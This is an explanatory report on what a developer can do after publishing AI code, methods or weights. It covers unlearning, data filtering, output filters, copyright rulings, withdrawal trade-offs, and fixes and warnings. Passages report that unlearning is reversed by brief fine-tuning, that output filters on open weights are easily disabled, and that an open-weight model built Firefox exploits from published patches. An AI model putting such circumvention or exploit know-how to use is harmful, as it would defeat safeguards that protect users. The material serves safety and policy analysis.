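Checkpoints could reduce the amount of retraining. If the training program reached the repository only once, halfway through, the company could go back to the last checkpoint before that point and repeat the second half without it. This would still take 2.2 million GPU-hours, and the company would need to know exactly when the training program reached the repository and every copy of it.

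The most realistic time to remove the code is therefore when a company trains its next model from scratch, because leaving out one repository then takes almost no extra work. But not every new version is trained from scratch, since companies also release improved versions of the same base model. Some of the old model's knowledge could also reach the new one if the company uses the old model to write training data.

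### Unlearning

Unlearning changes an existing model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. It takes far less computation than retraining, but it is much harder to tell whether it has worked.

The simplest approach is to train the model against the data. Ordinary training reduces the loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next:

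L(x) = −Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to increase the loss on the unwanted text, the reverse of ordinary training. This can easily damage other abilities, because the same weights also handle ordinary code. Developers therefore often add a second term that penalises the model for departing from the original model's predictions on other text.

In June 2025, *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* reported that the use of such methods on source code was still largely unexplored. In *Scrub It Out!* (2025), Chu, Wang and colleagues tested them on five code models that had memorised email addresses, passwords and access keys from GitHub. They also built their own method, CodeEraser, which raises the loss only on the secret and keeps training normally on the code around it.

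In the largest model tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CodeEraser cut the share of tokens the model predicted correctly in the targeted samples from 96% to 8%. This took about 25 minutes for 32 samples, or 47 seconds each. The model could still program as well as before, solving 61.7% of the problems on a coding benchmark at the first attempt, compared with 61.1% originally. After plain gradient ascent, it solved only 40.7%.

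Chu and colleagues counted a secret as forgotten once the model predicted it no better than it predicts code it has never seen. This standard is lenient for passwords, because ordinary code is easier to predict than a password should be. One of the smaller models met the standard while still predicting 45% of the tokens correctly.

CodeEraser takes 47 seconds for a sample of up to 512 tokens, so the team's whole repository would take a little over an hour. But it works well partly because a password is easy to separate from the program around it. The team would want the model to forget the program itself, which is mostly the same kind of Python as everything the company wants the model to remember.

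Other methods alter the model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. RMU, a well-known example, trains the model so that text on an unwanted subject produces a meaningless pattern in one of the middle layers, which leaves the later layers without useful information. The patterns for other text stay roughly the same.

A developer can also plan for removal before training by keeping different data in different parts of the model. If a company trained 20 separate modules, each on its own twentieth of the corpus, it could throw away and retrain only the module that had seen the repository. Ai2's FlexOlmo, from 2025, uses a version of this idea in which data owners train their own modules and whoever runs the model can leave any of them out. This approach suits a publisher with a large archive better than a team with 50,000 tokens, since nobody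 will build a separate module for every small repository. It also can't help with a model trained in the ordinary way.

### Does the knowledge come back?

A model that stops reproducing a text may still contain the information. Researchers check this with relearning tests, in which they train the model a little more and see whether it starts reproducing the text again.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a strict test of unlearning. A developer makes a model unlearn 100 unrelated facts, then a tester retrains it on 50 of them and asks about the other 50. If the model can now answer, those facts must still have been in the weights, because the retraining didn't include them. When Deeb and Roger ran tests of this kind in 2024, leading unlearning methods had recovery rates above 88%.

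The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as 10 unrelated examples brought back most of the dangerous abilities that RMU had seemed to remove. It also mentions that NPO, a gentler method related to gradient ascent, may be easy to reverse because it leaves the weights in a narrow region where the loss changes steeply in every direction, so a small change to the weights is enough to undo the unlearning.

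*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) used its own method, K-FADE, and two older ones to make models with 7 billion weights unlearn hazardous biology, then fine-tuned them for 200 steps on eight samples at a time. Nearly all of the lost performance returned. K-FADE held up best when the new material was ordinary Wikipedia text, but harmless papers on related biology were enough to undo it. For the team, the equivalent would be other people's papers on efficient language models. A researcher who fine-tuned a model on those could restore its knowledge of the team's method without having heard of that method.

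Newer methods have improved on this without solving the problem. *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 on its smallest test, where a model with 3 billion weights had to forget facts about invented authors. Yet both BLADE and a competing method did worse after the researchers trained the models on the forgotten facts again. That is a weaker test than Deeb and Roger's, since a model can learn the facts afresh. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) addressed this by comparing its unlearned model with one retrained without the facts. The unlearned model resisted relearning better than models treated with older methods, but not as well as the retrained one, so some trace of the facts probably survived.

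*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading unlearning methods have consistently failed within dozens of fine-tuning steps. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but when other researchers attack them, the best last for several hundred steps. Even if a defence survived thousands of steps, an attacker might need only a few minutes and tens of dollars to break it.

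How much this matters depends on who has the weights. If a model runs only on the company's servers, outsiders can't fine-tune it unless the company offers that as a service. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* points out that the company can then reapply the same unlearning update after each round of fine-tuning, with little compute. With an open-weight model, anyone can fine-tune it to reverse the unlearning, or use a copy they downloaded before the developer changed it.

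Unlearning can also worsen a model's answers to harmless questions. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a model may come to treat words from the forgotten text as a trigger and give worse answers whenever they appear. If the team had named its layer after a common word, answers to unrelated questions containing that word might suffer.

### Forgetting a text and forgetting a method

Nearly all these tests concern facts or passages that someone can list. An unlearning program needs such a list, which for the team's code would contain the files in the repository. The list wouldn't include a stranger's rewrite with different variable names, or a tutorial that explains the layer in other words.

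A model may be able to produce the method again without remembering the code or any description of it. Suppose the team's idea is to make most layers recurrent, give the rest full attention, and connect them in an unusual way. Even if the model forgot the repository completely, it would still know both kinds of layer from hundreds of other papers. If a user asked for a design that uses less memory on long texts, the model might work out the same combination, just as an engineer who had never seen the repository could. To prevent this, the company would have to remove the model's general knowledge of recurrent layers and attention, which would make it much less useful for designing language models.

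A model that has forgotten the method can also read it again if it is working as a coding agent and finds one of the team's forks. Casper and colleagues describe a model that had learned very little about biological threats but could answer questions about them when its prompt included a relevant textbook or paper. Some unlearning methods blocked such answers, but further fine-tuning removed that protection.

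### Leaving the data out from the start

Because knowledge is so hard to remove from a trained model, a company can try to keep it out of the training data. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers filtered texts about dangerous biology out of the training corpus. The resulting models contained much less knowledge of the subject, and some resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. One filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

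The evidence for filtering is mixed. OpenAI's researchers tested filtered data with the open-weight model gpt-oss and found the filtering ineffective. Casper and colleagues think the technique works best for a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for general tendencies such as toxicity or for narrow scientific topics. Mistakes in filtering are also hard to correct, because a company may discover them only at the end of a long training run.

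The team's repository is much easier to filter out of training data than the idea behind it. A company can exclude a repository by its address, without a sophisticated classifier, and the model then can't memorise those files unless copies appear elsewhere in its training data. The idea is a narrow technical topic, and filtering has done poorly on such topics. A filter would have to recognise every description of the architecture without discarding thousands of papers about similar ones.

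Filtering has one clear advantage over unlearning. If the information was never in the weights, fine-tuning on unrelated material cannot bring it back.

### Blocking the output

A company can also leave the weights unchanged and check what the model writes. An output filter compares each answer with a list of protected material and blocks or replaces anything that matches. GitHub's Copilot, for example, has a setting that blocks suggestions matching public code. A company can switch on the filter in a day, and it works even if the model has memorised the text perfectly.

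Filters that look for matching text are good at stopping long, exact copies but much worse at stopping a version with renamed variables, a translation into another programming language or an explanation in plain English. A stricter filter could block every answer that mentions the team's method, but it would also block answers to people who wanted to criticise the method or cite the paper.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, says it dropped one claim in its British lawsuit against Stability AI because Stability agreed to block certain prompts, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*. Getty had complained that these prompts made the image generator Stable Diffusion produce images too close to its own. According to the article, blocking a limited number of prompts was probably not much of a victory.

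Filters may become more important in Europe. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, gave an opinion in a case that the Hungarian publisher Like Company brought against Google over chatbot answers based on news articles. According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), Szpunar thinks it should count in a company's favour that it designed its chatbot to respect copyright and took measures to prevent infringement. He would not treat an occasional failure as decisive.

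None of this works for an open-weight model on someone else's computer. The filter is a separate program that checks the model's output, so a user who has the weights can run the model without it. Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable. They note that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month, and OpenAI has no way to check what any of those copies produce.

### Orders to delete a model

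Authorities have occasionally made companies destroy models. The best-known cases come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency:

- In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had to delete the face recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. The FTC had accused it of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts.
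- In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy any algorithms it had built with data that its Kurbo app collected from children without their parents' permission.
- In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete the photos from its face recognition system for catching shoplifters, along with any models developed from them.

In each case the FTC objected to how the company had collected or used people's personal data. The team's code isn't personal data, and a company that downloaded it under Apache 2.0 had permission. A developer might have a better argument against a company that publicly promised to exclude code on request and then trained on the developer's code after being asked not to, because the FTC can act against deceptive promises.

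Europe's right to erasure covers personal data, so an engineer could use it to complain about a model that gives out their home address, but it doesn't give anyone the right to have a model forget an architecture.

An order to delete a model binds only the company that receives it. If the company had already published the weights, the order would have the same limits as a recall under the AI Act.

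### Do the weights contain copies?

Copyright could be a more general route. If a model's weights count in law as containing a copy of a work, the owner could ask a court to stop the company from keeping or distributing that model. Courts in Munich and London gave very different answers on whether weights contain such copies, within a week of each other in November 2025.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce lyrics by Herbert Grönemeyer, Helene Fischer and others. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics twice, once when the model memorised them and again when it gave them to users (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). The lyrics existed in the model only as probability values spread over many parameters,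 but according to the law firm CMS, it was enough for the court that the model could produce them in recognisable form.

OpenAI has appealed. It argues that its models learn statistical relationships and store no copies that anyone could simply retrieve, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). Some commentators agree, including Wyczik, who argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" too far and undermined the EU's exception for text and data mining.

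The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, when it ruled against Suno, a music-generation service whose output resembled songs such as "Daddy Cool". Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* reports that the court found a stored work to be an unlawful copy even if users never see it, as long as a simple, open-ended prompt can retrieve all of it. Suno had trained the model in the United States, but this did not change the outcome. Suno, too, has announced an appeal.

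In London, the High Court held that Stable Diffusion "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's photographs, according to Sidley's *The UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision*. The law firm Burges Salmon points out that Getty never claimed the model stored copies. Getty argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" because making its weights in the UK would have infringed copyright. GEMA, by contrast, could show in court that lyrics had been memorised, so the two courts disagree less than their rulings suggest.

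The High Court also didn't decide whether training itself is illegal. Getty had dropped that claim for lack of evidence that any of the training took place in the UK. Companies can therefore avoid UK copyright law by training abroad, according to the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026).

Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025. Tobitt (2025) reports that the judge who granted it saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software in general. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. A win for Getty might affect open-weight models more than closed ones. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains that Stability brings the weights into the UK only when people download them. The web version runs on servers abroad,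 so it would presumably be lawful.

The EU's Court of Justice may settle part of the argument, but perhaps not the part about weights. Szpunar thinks the exception for text and data mining allows training in principle, if the developer meets its conditions. The Munich court had applied the exception to compiling a corpus but not to training. However, Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical because nobody has shown that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, so the judges may not answer them. The judges usually follow their advisers and will rule in the coming months, according to Landauro and Foo (2026) in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*.

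These rulings are of very little help to someone who has granted an open licence. Even if the Munich court is right that a model can contain copies, GEMA won because OpenAI had no permission to make them. The court rejected OpenAI's argument that rights holders had implicitly consented by putting their works online, but the team consented explicitly by granting the licence.

The team could still rely on the licence's conditions. If the weights contained a copy of the team's code, a company that published the weights without the licence and notices would be breaking the terms. But the company could fix that by adding a text file, leaving the model unchanged. A developer who had used the GPL would have a stronger claim, because its conditions are harder to meet, and one who had published without a licence would be in much the same position as GEMA. All of them would first have to show that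 the model can reproduce their code, and a model is unlikely to be able to reproduce a small repository that appeared once in the corpus.

US lawsuits over AI training have mostly been about whether it is fair use. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that it was not fair use for Ross Intelligence, a start-up, to train a legal search tool on Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions. This appears to be the first decision on AI training by a federal appeals court, according to Legal 500's *Third Circuit Ruling In AI Copyright Lawsuit Rejects Fair Use Defense* (2026). Ross competed directly with Thomson Reuters, so other courts may treat general-purpose models differently. If they follow the ruling, AI companies will need permission for more of their training data, but the team has already given them permission to use its code.

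## What can a developer do after publication?

Besides deleting its repository, the team can change an exposed password, keep its next version private, fix mistakes in the public version, or warn people whom the release puts at risk. Some of these steps work even if strangers have already copied everything.

### Is withdrawal worth attempting?

A developer can start with a simple estimate:

harm avoided = harm per month × share of users deterred × months until an equivalent is public

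The harm per month is the damage that misuse of the release would do if the official copy stayed up. The share deterred is the fraction of that misuse that stops because people can no longer find the official copy. The number of months matters because withdrawal stops helping once somebody else publishes something just as useful. The developer then subtracts the loss to legitimate users and any extra harm from people who hear about the release only because it was withdrawn.

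Here is the calculation for two invented cases. All the inputs are assumptions, expressed in dollars only to make them easy to compare.

| | Obscure repository after two days | Popular model after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per month (assumed) | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Share deterred (assumed) | 80% | 5% |
| Months until an equivalent is public (assumed) | 6 | 2 |
| Harm avoided | $4,800 | $5,000 |
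| Cost to legitimate users (assumed) | $200 | $60,000 |
| Extra harm from attention (assumed) | $0 | $6,700 |
| Net result of withdrawal | $4,600 gained | $61,700 lost |

In the first case, two honest users each lose two hours, valued at $50 an hour. In the second, 300 projects each spend four hours switching to another model, and news of the removal doubles misuse for four days.

Withdrawing the popular model would be a mistake here even if the model were much more harmful. Deterring 5% of misuse for two months would prevent 0.10 months' worth of harm, but four days of doubled misuse would add 0.13 months' worth, so withdrawal would increase total harm however large the monthly harm was. If withdrawal deterred 30% of misuse instead, it would prevent a net 0.47 months' worth of harm, which would justify the $60,000 once the harm exceeded about $129,000 a month.

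It is easy to overestimate how much harm withdrawing a release prevents, because the people who give up at a dead link probably do less damage than those who keep looking. A teenager who wants to imitate a friend's voice may lose interest, but a professional fraudster will look for another copy. If fraudsters cause most of the harm, withdrawal could deter 80% of users and prevent only 20% of the harm.

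The estimate is also not very useful for rare disasters. A developer who fears that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would have to multiply a tiny, unknown probability by an enormous loss, and could get almost any answer.

Private data is a much easier case. If the release contains customers' home addresses, nobody else will publish an equivalent, so the number of months in the formula has no limit. Withdrawal is then nearly always worthwhile, even if it stops only a few people from seeing the file.

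### How soon does an equivalent appear?

For weights, the best evidence comes from comparing open-weight and closed models. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reports that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The four-month gap amounted to 8 points on Epoch AI's index of model capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

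Other tests show a longer delay. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, or focused more on tests that everyone can see.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight and closed models on hacking. On short tasks, the best open-weight model tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI found a gap of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.2's successor.

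These figures all measure how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. Withdrawing an open-weight model may gain its developer much less time, because equally good open models may already be available. Withdrawing an ordinary chat model could gain no time at all. Withdrawing the best open model might gain a few months, and withdrawing a specialised model that few others are trying to build might gain more.

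Models that people can run at home take a little longer to catch up with the leading models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the leading models' performance within a year.

There is less evidence about methods, but independent discovery can happen very quickly. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes a graduate student at MIT and two cryptographers at the University of California who worked on the same problem with the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. They submitted their papers three hours apart. One case doesn't show how long rediscovery usually takes, and slow rediscoveries are less likely to be reported. Such coincidences will probably become more common as more researchers put the same questions to the same models.

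Competitors may not need a published description of a method to reproduce it. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight reasoning model. DeepSeek had learned from the announcement that the approach worked, and OpenAI could not have undone that by withdrawing o1 or the announcement.

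Six months is a reasonable guess for the team's architecture, which combines familiar layers and takes little compute to test, though three months would not be surprising.

### Does removal deter people or attract them?

Withdrawal deters some people, but slowly. Peng and colleagues checked a 20% sample of the papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, the two image datasets withdrawn in 2019. In the sampled papers published in 2020, researchers had used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times, and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. Across all the citing papers from that year, that would be roughly 270 and 365 uses.

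Use of MS-Celeb-1M seems to have fallen by December 2022. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects still using it, compared with 21 in the earlier study. But the two studies searched in different ways, and researchers may have moved to newer datasets for other reasons. A drop over three years would also not help a developer whose release will have an equivalent in six months.

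Neither dataset's creators clearly told people to stop using it. Microsoft told a journalist that it had taken MS-Celeb-1M down "because the research challenge is over". That explanation gave researchers no reason to avoid using copies. Peng and colleagues think a clearer statement could have influenced researchers, as well as journals and conferences, which can refuse papers that use withdrawn data.

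Removal can also make people curious, an outcome known as the Streisand effect. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) measured it for Kiwi Farms, a web forum associated with harassment. On 3 September 2022 the internet company Cloudflare stopped protecting the forum from attacks that flood a site with traffic. Worldwide searches for the forum rose sevenfold, and visits to its sites roughly doubled the next day. The increase lasted only a few days. Several other companies then cut the forum off too, and by the end of the year it had about half as many active users and posts as before.

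Withdrawing a model is unlikely to work as well as taking a forum offline. A forum needs a running server and users who know where to find it, so it loses members with every interruption. But one person can keep using a copy of a model on a laptop with no internet connection.

The best evidence on attention comes from *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025), which compared the circulation of banned books with that of similar books that were not banned. Circulation of the 25 most frequently banned titles rose by 12% in the six months after the first ban, and by about 11% even in states with no bans. There was no measurable effect for the other 443 banned books.

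Among the top 25, the increase came entirely from less experienced authors, whose books gained about 25%. Books widely discussed on Twitter gained about as much, while less visible ones barely changed. The bans seem to have drawn attention to little-known books.

If the team deletes its repository without comment, the repository will probably be like one of those 443 books. But if someone with a large following posts about the deletion, an unknown team has more to lose than Microsoft, because most readers of the post will be learning about the architecture for the first time.

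### Should the work have been public at all?

Some people who worry about dangerous AI think developers should publish almost no AI research. They expect almost any useful idea, including one from safety research, to advance AI's capabilities more than its safety, because far more people are working on capabilities. They also reject the excuse that an idea is already public, because many people who could use it may not have noticed it yet.

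On this view, the team should take the repository down even if that stops only a few readers. It should also avoid announcing the withdrawal, since that would draw more attention to the idea.

Other safety researchers reply that ideas that advance AI are rare, and that it is hard to get anyone to take a new one seriously. They argue that the big laboratories already have more ideas than they can test and mainly need to know which ones work. Secrecy, they add, also prevents safety researchers from correcting each other's mistakes. If these critics are right, the most sensitive part of the team's release may be the table of test results, because it gives a competitor a reason to try the architecture. A team that has published only a description can still withhold its results.

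The withdrawal estimate can easily leave out the benefits of openness. AISI points out that people can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change it or switch it off. AISI also needs access to weights for some of its safety research. But it warns that once developers publish weights, they permanently lose the ability to monitor use, ban users or improve the safeguards on every copy.

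Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both could be right about different victims, since Hugging Face has engineers who can set up a new defence in a day.

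In *You Should Write More Online*, the writer Gwern recommends writing for the public web so that language models will learn from it. Gwern uploads source code to GitHub with a lot of documentation, explanation and examples, hoping that future models will be more useful for the same kind of work, and would even pay to have the site included in training data. If the team wants people to use its architecture, it may want coding models to be trained on material about it, and other people would probably have to write some of that material.

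In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. If the closed models are safe, their developers and users have that long to discover and prepare for a danger before anyone can download a model with the same abilities. Alexander is neutral about a ban on open weights and expects governments to act once open models cause visible harm, such as a billion-dollar hack.

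This argument depends on small disasters coming before large ones. Alexander expects AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an attack that killed two people would lead to a ban before another could kill a whole town. He admits that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so there might be no small attack to serve as a warning.

A six-month lead also helps only if defenders use it. A bank with a security team can do a lot in that time, but a small-town hospital may not have installed last year's updates. There is no lead if an open-weight model is itself the most capable of its kind, as a specialised model may be.

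The case for withholding the team's architecture would have been stronger before publication, when doing so would have disadvantaged nobody and could have kept the idea private. Withdrawing it after two months would gain the team very little. A developer that has released the weights of a model that could cause serious harm has much more reason to act, even late, because most people cannot make their own.

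### Record the release and change exposed passwords

Before removing anything, the developer should save a complete copy of the release and record the commit identifiers, the dates, the licence and the names of all public forks. This takes about half an hour, and some of the information soon disappears. GitHub shows owners how many times people have cloned a repository only for the past 14 days, and an owner who deletes the repository loses that count.

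The fork and clone counts help the developer decide whether withdrawal has any chance. It might work if there are three forks and five clones, but it won't if there are 3,000 forks. The saved copy also helps prove what the developer published and when, in case somebody later removes the copyright notices or tries to patent the idea. The record will still be incomplete because it leaves out private copies.

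If the release contains a working password or access key, the developer should change it first. This takes a few minutes and makes the old one useless in every copy, including those the developer will never find. The developer should then check the service's logs, because somebody may have already used the password or key, and changing it doesn't undo any earlier use. This approach doesn't work for information that nobody can change, such as a customer's date of birth.

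### Leave it up, mark it, restrict it or delete it

Leaving the release up is often the best choice when many people have copies and the harm is small. Most people look for corrections and warnings on the official page. If the developer removes it, they may end up with a copy that has neither, like the copy of WizardLM-2 that didn't mention the missing safety test.

Withdrawal can also hinder research by leaving outsiders with nothing to examine. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of how developers filter large web datasets, points out that when an open dataset disappears, companies can keep using private ones with the same faults.

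A developer can mark a release as deprecated, which means leaving it available with a notice that people should stop using it. This takes minutes and breaks nothing. The notice should give the reason and name a replacement, but many users will be slow to switch. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) examined 323 open-source projects that use downloadable models. The projects changed their models from one version to the next in only 406 of 2,814 cases, about a third as often as they changed ordinary code libraries. They also tended to add new models without removing the old ones.

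If the developer needs time to think, restricting new downloads is better than deleting the release. The developer can make a GitHub repository private, or require people to request access to a model on Hugging Face. Either change takes effect at once, and the developer can reverse it later. These restrictions stop most casual newcomers, and access requests also give the developer a way to contact future users. However, people may notice the change and look for existing copies.

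Deletion makes the most sense when the release contains private data, or within the first few days of an obscure release. Before deleting a model, the developer should consider which programs will break. Many programs download a model from Hugging Face when someone first runs them. Existing users may have a saved copy, but new users will get an error message, and so will existing users who buy a new computer.

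A developer who deletes a release should leave a short page in its place with the reason, the licence and a contact address. Peng and colleagues found that after MS-Celeb-1M was withdrawn, its website contained only filler text. Its licence, which had prohibited sharing the dataset, was no longer officially available, so someone who found a copy could easily have missed that rule. The explanation should not be detailed enough to lead people to the dangerous part. "We removed this because it contained personal data" gives an honest user enough information without naming the file.

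### Ask the people who have copies

The team could ask the owners of its three forks to delete their copies. If all three agreed, every public copy on GitHub the team knew about could be gone within a few days. The team should ask privately, because visitors who saw a public request on a fork's page would learn that somebody wants the code to disappear.

A developer can ask the owners of copies to remove them, but the owners can refuse because the Apache licence lets them keep the code. They are more likely to help if the reason concerns someone else, such as a colleague whose address appears in an old file, than if the developer has changed its mind. Asking is hopeless once there are hundreds of copies, and the developer can't contact the owners of private clones it doesn't know about.

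A host such as GitHub will usually want a legal reason or a breach of its own rules before it removes a copy. Rights holders with a legal claim can get many copies removed at once. Nearly half of the repositories that GitHub took down for copyright reasons in 2025 were removed in August and November, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. TorrentFreak thinks a few complaints about projects with many forks probably caused this. But the developer has no copyright claim against someone who follows its licence.

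GitHub also tends to protect developers when a claim is doubtful. If it can't tell whether a project illegally bypasses copy protection, it leaves the project online. It also has a million-dollar fund to help developers defend themselves.

The team can also ask the maintainers of public datasets to leave its repository out. This takes a few minutes and could keep the repository out of the next version of The Stack, which may be a year or more away, but it won't change existing copies. The request is public and names the repository, so it might draw attention the team wants to avoid.

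### Change what comes next

The developer has full control over work that nobody else has seen. If it has found better training settings since October, it can keep them private, and nobody outside can get them from a fork. Withholding new work costs nothing, takes effect immediately, and works best for a project that is still improving quickly.

A developer can hold back the next version, but other people may continue the work, as volunteers did with VibeVoice, and competitors may find the same improvements within a few months. If the published version already does everything people want, they won't mind going without the next one.

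The team could instead publish later versions under stricter terms. That might persuade companies to pay for a licence, but the October version will stay free.

Developers can also be more careful the next time they release weights. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach, in which developers make a model more widely available only as they gather evidence that it is safe. A developer could start with a few outside testers, then offer the model through its own servers, and publish the weights only if no serious problem appears. OpenAI delayed an open-weight model in 2025 because of safety concerns. A delay of a few weeks may annoy people, but it is much easier than trying to recover the model afterwards. A tiered release can still fail if the testers miss something, or if a competitor publishes a similar model untested.

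### Publish fixes and warnings

Sometimes improving the public version does more good than removing it. Suppose a popular model's software has a bug that lets a malicious file take over a user's computer, and this costs users $50,000 a month. If the developer publishes a fix and 60% of users install it, that prevents $30,000 of harm a month. If the developer deletes the repository instead, existing users still have the bug and no longer know where to get a fix.

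The same can be true of a research mistake. If the team discovers that its architecture gives wrong results on long texts, a correction on the official page will help anyone who checks it. Removing the page would leave the mistake in every copy, and people who build on those copies would have to discover it themselves.

*Who's in and who's out?* suggests rebuilding a flawed dataset from material known to be safe and ethically collected. Filtering the old version is quicker, but filters miss some harmful content. The new version won't erase the old one, though it gives researchers a reason to switch.

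Developers can also publish tools that help others defend themselves. The maker of a voice-cloning model, for example, could release a detector for the model's audio. A bank could then check suspicious calls, whichever copy of the model a fraudster had used. A detector may take weeks to build, can stop working when somebody modifies the model, and can wrongly flag a real person's voice. The networking company Cisco has released another kind of defensive tool, open-weight models called Antares that search code for security holes, according to The Next Web.

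A published fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Firefox's developers publish changes to the browser's source code before the finished update reaches users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

A research project has a bigger problem than Firefox does, because its users usually have to install each update by hand. The developer should therefore have the update ready when the fix becomes public, and describe the security hole in detail only later. If a few companies account for most of the use, they should get the update first.

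### Tell the people at risk

If the release endangers a particular person or company, the developer should tell them privately, on the same day if possible and before any public announcement. This step is listed last only because most releases don't need it.

Suppose the team included a test file with the internal address and login details of a partner's server. The partner can change the login within an hour, which protects the server however many copies of the file exist. If the team apologised publicly before the login was changed, it would encourage people to try the login while it still worked.

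If a model turns out to be good at attacking one particular product, it also makes sense to warn the product's maker privately. The maker can fix the weakness, while the model's developer can only remove one copy of the model. The developer could also tell a body such as AISI, which tests models for dangerous abilities and may be able to judge how serious the problem is.

Private warnings fail when there are too many people to contact or when recipients ignore them. If a week passes without an answer and people are still in danger, the developer may have to warn the public, leaving out the details an attacker would need.

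### What is still useful, and when

| Time since release | Code | Method | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Change exposed keys. Save a record, then make the repository private while deciding. Write to any fork owners. | Take the description down without an announcement. Delete the arXiv paper if it is not public yet. Keep test results private. | Restrict downloads immediately if a safety test is missing. Delete if the danger is serious, and explain why. |
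| Weeks | Withdraw only if there are few copies or the harm is large. Ask for dataset exclusion. Fix bugs in the public version. | Hold back improvements. Decide whether to apply for a US patent, which is possible for one year. | Compare the model with other open ones before withdrawing it. Publish warnings, a detector or a safer version. |
| A year | Usually leave it up, mark it as deprecated and keep fixing security holes. Still remove private data. | Correct mistakes in the description. Withdrawal will achieve almost nothing if other people have used the idea. | Usually leave it up with a warning, since similar models probably exist. Withdraw it if it is still unusually dangerous, and tell the people most at risk. |
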